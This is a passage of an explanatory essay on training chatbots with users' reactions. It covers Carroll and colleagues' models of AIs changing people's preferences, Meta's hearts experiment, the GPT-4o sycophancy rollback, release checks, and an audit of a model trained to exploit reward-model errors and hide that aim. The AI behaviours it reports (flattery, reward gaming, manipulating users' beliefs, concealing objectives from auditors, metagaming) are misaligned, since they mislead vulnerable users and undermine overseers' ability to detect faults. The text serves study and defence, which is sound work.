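The function f rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), for example, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 counts 1.6 times as much as raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9.

The customer's original self would rate the future with the quiet machine at 0.8 and the future where the AI had taught her not to mind noise at 0.3. The AI therefore no longer gains by changing her to suit the noisy machine. It also can't raise the average by creating new, easily pleased people, because they wouldn't be on the list.

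Yudkowsky's institute gave the paper a prize for AI safety research, although Hibbard said he couldn't prove the design safe. He noted that the modelled people imagine a future instead of living in it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. But he argued that the AI would avoid causing human extinction because nearly everyone rates it extremely low. His argument depends on the models correctly predicting people's reactions to futures unlike anything in the data, which is where reward models tend to fail. A modelled person also explores each future only briefly, so the AI might choose one that looked good during a short visit, as the simulated robot chose a position that looked like a grasp on camera.

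People also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that had fixed its list and values in 1750 would still be serving the opinions of that year. Hibbard asked whether the AI should update them periodically and saw risks in doing so. He returned to the design in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), where he described the agent as relearning people's values from time to time. He left open how people today would rate futures in which their own values had changed.

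### Before, during or after

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this question with a model in which a person's reward function depends on their current state of mind. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a believer, who values each further showing at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state.

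To compare the possible judges, suppose that the AI shows him conspiracy theories five days in a row, and that a day when it does nothing is always worth 0.

| Who judges all five days | Conspiracy theories every day | Nothing every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was before | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is afterwards | +500 | 0 |

Converting Bob is worthwhile from the third day if his feelings on each day count, or after one day if only his final opinion counts.

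Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences should count. The table applies them to Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Preferences that count | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Any change pays if the later gains are large enough |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him | His earlier objections count for nothing |
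| Those he had at the start | Nothing | If he had started as a believer, the AI would keep him one |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Nothing | The AI can't help him outgrow them |
| Those at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Nothing | Rules out teaching and therapy, which work by changing people |
| Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | Nothing | Rewards clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
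| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those he could come to have: the AI acts only if none of them prefers inaction | Nothing | Often leaves nothing that the AI may do |

Serving someone's original preferences, as Hibbard's 2012 design does, can make that person miserable, even though it seems to give the AI no reason to change those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he hates it and values each further period at −10. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. So will an AI that uses the preferences he would have had without its influence, because he would have gone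 on wanting to be a poet.

Carroll and colleagues also consider an AI that serves the preferences a person has at each moment and can change her once, permanently. They prove that a sufficiently far-sighted AI will always do so if the change would make her happier on average over the very long run than she could ever be without it. Any initial loss is finite, so the unending gains eventually outweigh it. Looking only a short way ahead removes this incentive but can reward clickbait.

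In their view, ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles the approach that counts final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after it has had the chance to persuade them. The same concern applies to hindsight feedback from real people. Someone who gives a rating six months later knows more about the outcome, but the AI has also had six months to influence them.

The numbers in Bob's case also fit a reluctant beginner who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Many people would approve of encouraging her, even though few want an AI to turn anyone into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right answer.

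Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each answer can fail but not how often it would. In these examples, the AI knows every preference a person could have and how its actions would change them, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. The answers that compare the AI with inaction are also hard to apply in practice, because we can't easily tell what someone would have wanted if they had never used a chatbot. Still, the researchers point out that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that AI systems can too.

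### Contentment with less

Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that calming her worries works better than encouraging good habits. It supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

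Philosophers and economists discussed such cases as *adaptive preferences* long before chatbots. The political theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live in lasting poverty or subordination may learn to want little and be content with it. Their satisfaction is then weak evidence of whether they are well fed, safe or free.

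A simple formula shows why this matters for a reward. Suppose that

satisfaction = what a person has − what she expects.

An AI earns the same reward for raising a person's satisfaction by one point whether it improves her circumstances or lowers her expectations. If better housing costs a hundred times as much as persuading her that her present flat is all anyone could hope for, the AI will persuade her. Hibbard gave unhappiness extra weight to direct help to those who need it most, but under this formula that weight would also give the AI the strongest incentive to lower the expectations of the worst off.

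However, adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A keen runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted her preferences to what is possible, and it would be odd to say her happiness doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them on reflection. Ignoring the runner's own verdict would also let someone else decide how well her life is going, which Hibbard wanted to avoid when he chose life satisfaction.

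The philosopher L. W. Sumner defends this view more fully in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argues that welfare is being happy with one's life, provided that the happiness is *authentic*, meaning that the person is informed about her circumstances and her judgment is her own. By this standard, the swimmer's contentment counts fully, but the contentment of someone raised to expect nothing is doubtful. The standard also explains what is wrong with an AI making people easier to satisfy, since a judgment the AI has engineered is not the person's own.

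Sumner's condition is much harder to turn into a reward than satisfaction itself. Compare Alice with a woman who is equally satisfied and eats the same food, but who read about the risks and decided that she would rather enjoy her meals than live a few years longer. A perfect measure of lasting satisfaction would give both the same score. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know how each woman came to her view and decide which kinds of influence were legitimate. Asking the women wouldn't reveal the difference, because Alice, too, now endorses what her assistant did.

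## Releasing a model trained on users' reactions

A company that has trained a chatbot on users' reactions has to decide whether to release it, though nobody can yet tell from a user's satisfaction today how well her life will go later. Meta and OpenAI have each described a case in some detail. Meta's researchers trained versions of a chatbot to earn more hearts and recorded what else changed. OpenAI released an update trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days.

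### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, which they had chosen partly for their link with return visits. They trained it on a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Because hearts are rare, they included enough hearted replies to make up 10% of the data. Given one hearted reply and one without a heart, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time.

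Han and colleagues then checked whether the model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. The model scored the replies of ten past versions to the same 10,000 prompts, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had measured in live tests. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block any version that users would like less. They warned against using it alone, because it mainly captured a positive tone and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score works once a chatbot has been trained to raise it.

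For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' comparisons and 0.3 on a safety reward, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
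|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller rise is much less certain, with a margin of error from 0.7% to 18.7%.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but a reward score has no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. A gap of 0.25 points implies that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies 52%. This conversion is rough because it applies the average gap to every prompt.

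The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not anyone was leaving. In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, the user typed gibberish and the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Chai had instead rewarded continued conversation, which made chats longer.

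The training setup probably made this easier because each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a premature goodbye on a prompt used for hearts was not penalized for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In the experiment, they limited the problem by trying different weights for the rewards.

The replies also became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Cheng and colleagues found that people seeking relationship advice prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Meta's measures don't show whether the model's relationship advice got better or worse.

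### Thumbs at OpenAI

The main source on the second case is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Since May 2024, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training separately, combined those that helped and evaluated the result. The April 2025 update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

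Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary reward, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering reply's score. If the starting model flatters half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy gives these results.

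| Changes included | Flattering reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | −0.2 | 12% |
| Three | +0.2 | 88% |

Testing each change separately would reveal almost no flattery. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

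- On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
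- On Tuesday 29 April, it published a first explanation, and on 2 May a longer one.

According to OpenAI, the update made ChatGPT not only flatter users but also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users. One told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking so clearly. Another said that after an hour's conversation, ChatGPT insisted the user was a messenger from God.

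Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run on stored prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely repeated the kind of judgment that the new reward had already trained the model to win. Some expert testers who talked to the model thought it "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles included avoiding it.

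The company therefore had favourable numbers and an uneasy feeling among some of its experts. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call". It promised several changes:

- to let problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
- to add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- to give hands-on testing more weight;
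- to let volunteers try some models before launch;
- to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI at first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025).

### Five checks before release

These cases and the earlier experiments suggest what a developer should check before releasing a model trained on users' reactions. The checks are listed roughly in the order the retailer could do them, except that experts should have the final say.

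| Check | What to measure | What gaming looks like | Case it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality measure kept out of training | Accuracy, sycophancy and blind comparisons by people who know the subject | Ratings rise while this measure stays flat or falls | The GPT-4o update, if the measure had covered sycophancy |
| Response habits | How often words, tones and moves such as follow-up questions appear in each version | A habit grows with the weight on the reward, whether or not it fits the conversation | Meta's goodbyes |
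| Vulnerable groups | Harmful replies to people who show signs of dependence, delusion or crisis | The average looks fine, but this group gets worse advice | Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which encouraged harm in the 2% of users who rewarded it |
| Ratings after outcomes | Ratings, returns and regret once people have acted on the advice | High ratings at first, much lower ones later | Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot |
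| Expert judgment that can stop a release | Experts' written objections after long conversations with the model | The numbers look good and the experts are uneasy | The GPT-4o update |

A test outside training can still miss faults it doesn't cover. OpenAI's offline tests included mathematics, coding and general chat, and the model could do well on all of these while flattering its users. The retailer would need a test question from a customer who is wrong about spin speed, as well as questions about prices.

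Detecting a change in a model's habits can take little data. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes used earlier, about 1,300 replies from each version are enough to detect a rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2%, whereas detecting a 9.7% rise in hearts takes about 1.8 million messages per version. Knowing what to count is harder. Han and colleagues reported no visible gaming in the version with the smaller weight because they did not see it repeat goodbyes, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. A developer could have a program list every word and phrase that has become more common, then ask someone to judge whether the increases in the most common ones make sense.

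Vulnerable users are too few to noticeably affect an average rating. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. If an update lowered each of these users' ratings by a full star, the average across all users would fall by 0.0015 stars. To detect a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 2% in this group, a developer would need about 2,400 of their conversations with each version. If these users chatted as often as everyone else, the developer would have to read about 1.6 million randomly sampled conversations per version to find that many. Developers therefore have to seek out these users' conversations or simulate them. The simulations must contain the cues that trigger harmful replies, which standard sycophancy tests lacked in the study by Williams and colleagues.

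Ratings given after the outcome is known take the longest to collect. The retailer could release its new chatbot to a small group of customers first, wait until their machines have arrived and ask for their ratings again. Simulated hindsight would give an earlier but less reliable answer.

An expert's unease is also easier to act on if the company has gathered evidence for it. Suppose five experts each talk to the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and all five name the new one as the worse adviser. If the versions were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. Experts can still be wrong, and a veto may delay a good update. In the GPT-4o case, users would have lost little from a delay of a week or two.

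### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described work with more than 170 mental-health experts that reduced undesired replies by 65–80%. With the same update, OpenAI created standard test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with OpenAI's rules on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%.

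OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling (2026) in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, Digital Trends reports in *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

Later tests use simulated users who keep responding to the chatbot, which can reveal faults that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, gives the share of replies that followed company policy in deliberately difficult conversations.

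| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.1% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 were clearly worse than those for GPT-5.4, so a developer has to repeat these tests with every version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both categories.

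These tests cover only part of what went wrong in April 2025, because a chatbot can discourage dependence and still praise a terrible business plan. The GPT-5.6 card's table of contents has no entry for sycophancy, so readers can't easily look up whether the promised tests affected that release.

OpenAI has also begun to simulate how a new model will behave before releasing it, a method it introduced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes past conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and uses an AI judge to count the faults. Because the conversations are ordinary, it is harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 that looked at faults whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these, the forecast was right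 92% of the time about whether the fault would become more or less common. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that unacceptable mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

A rehearsal of this kind would have a good chance of catching a model that praises everything. It would be worse at catching one that influences users gradually, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation and no user answers the new one. If the retailer's new chatbot had learned to open with gloomy remarks and earn five stars at the end, rewriting only the last reply would not reveal that pattern.

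### Auditing a model that aims to please its reward model

Meta's chatbot said "bye" because training had reinforced that habit. A more capable model might learn the more general aim of doing whatever it expects reward models to score highly, including things its training never rewarded. Counting familiar habits would not reveal that aim, because new habits could appear after release.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective to test whether investigators could discover it. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and lower scores to replies that advise seeing a doctor. They first trained the model on fictional articles, memos and chat logs that described these errors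 as established facts, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

The model also began to exploit the other five more often, although training had not rewarded this. In another test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which described a new quirk of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers in code blocks. When they then asked about one of the other articles, the model sometimes put its answer in a code block. It followed new preferences more often when an article attributed them to reward models than to people such as mathematicians, so it had not simply become more suggestible. The same test could be run on Meta's chatbot. If the chatbot had merely picked up a habit, reading about a new preference should not affect its replies.

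The researchers also trained the model not to admit its aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. One of its odd behaviours was ending poems with verses about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Total hours of work before the key discovery | Succeeded? |
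|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Conversation and training data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation only | Over 70, without making it | No |

Team 1 used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, looked at which features became active and found one linked to the fictional documents. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's reply, as if the model were making private notes about what not to mention. The continuations kept referring to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced Team 1's tool in this case,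 if the investigator had thought of a suitable query.

The exercise was easier than a real audit in one important way. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main collection given to the teams spelled out the errors that the model was exploiting. If a retailer trained a model on star ratings, auditors would have no such documents to find, because the same lesson would be spread over thousands of ratings. The exercise was harder in another way, since developers don't normally train a model to keep its aim secret. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size, so the hours they took are weak evidence of which technique is best. The result supports giving auditors the training data, but it doesn't show that they would find an aim learned from ratings alone.

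Developers can also look for this aim in the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI now measures *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only doing the task. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading it.

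### What developers say and what outsiders can check

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has promised to stop training on users' reactions. OpenAI's list of changes after April 2025 does not rule out using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and the company wrote that it is responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as signals that Meta could train on next. A company could also keep a promise to favour "long-term satisfaction" while rewarding return visits, which can come from habit.

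Public rules mostly cover how a chatbot should behave and don't specify what reward to train it with. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should act, states that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", as quoted by Georgetown Law. In the Astra card, OpenAI adds that its model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. A company could follow both rules and still train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as long as its other rewards were strong enough to prevent flattery.

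The Astra card also describes a safer use for users' reactions. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported factual errors and tested whether the new model repeated the errors. This way, the company can use complaints to find possible errors, and someone can check the facts before anything counts as a mistake. The retailer could do the same with its one-star chats.

Outsiders can test how a released chatbot behaves. Digital Trends cites a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also cites work by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a public test whose results include a label, based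 on food labels, that shows how well each model avoids harms such as sycophancy.

Anyone can try a simple version. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. In a new chat she claimed the opposite, and it answered "Broadly, yes". Both replies also added qualifications. Two chats prove little, but a researcher could repeat the comparison thousands of times.

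Outsiders may also be able to simulate a release without a company's private data. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog summary of OpenAI's research, reports that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. At the WildChat error, a forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 could mean anything from about 4 to 24, so outsiders could notice a large change but not a small one.

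Little is publicly known about the training itself. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also listed open questions, including which tests the company used to approve the April update, what score counted as a pass and who signed off on it. OpenAI has since added many test results to its system cards, but these don't show how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have in the reward. Court cases may reveal some of this. Digital Trends reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, but cautions that the reported links don't prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

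Outsiders also can't tell from a model's better behaviour what the company has fixed. On the night of 27 April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm before the company had replaced the model. Someone who tested the chatbot early the next morning might have found that it flattered them less, but they couldn't have known that the replies still came from the model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
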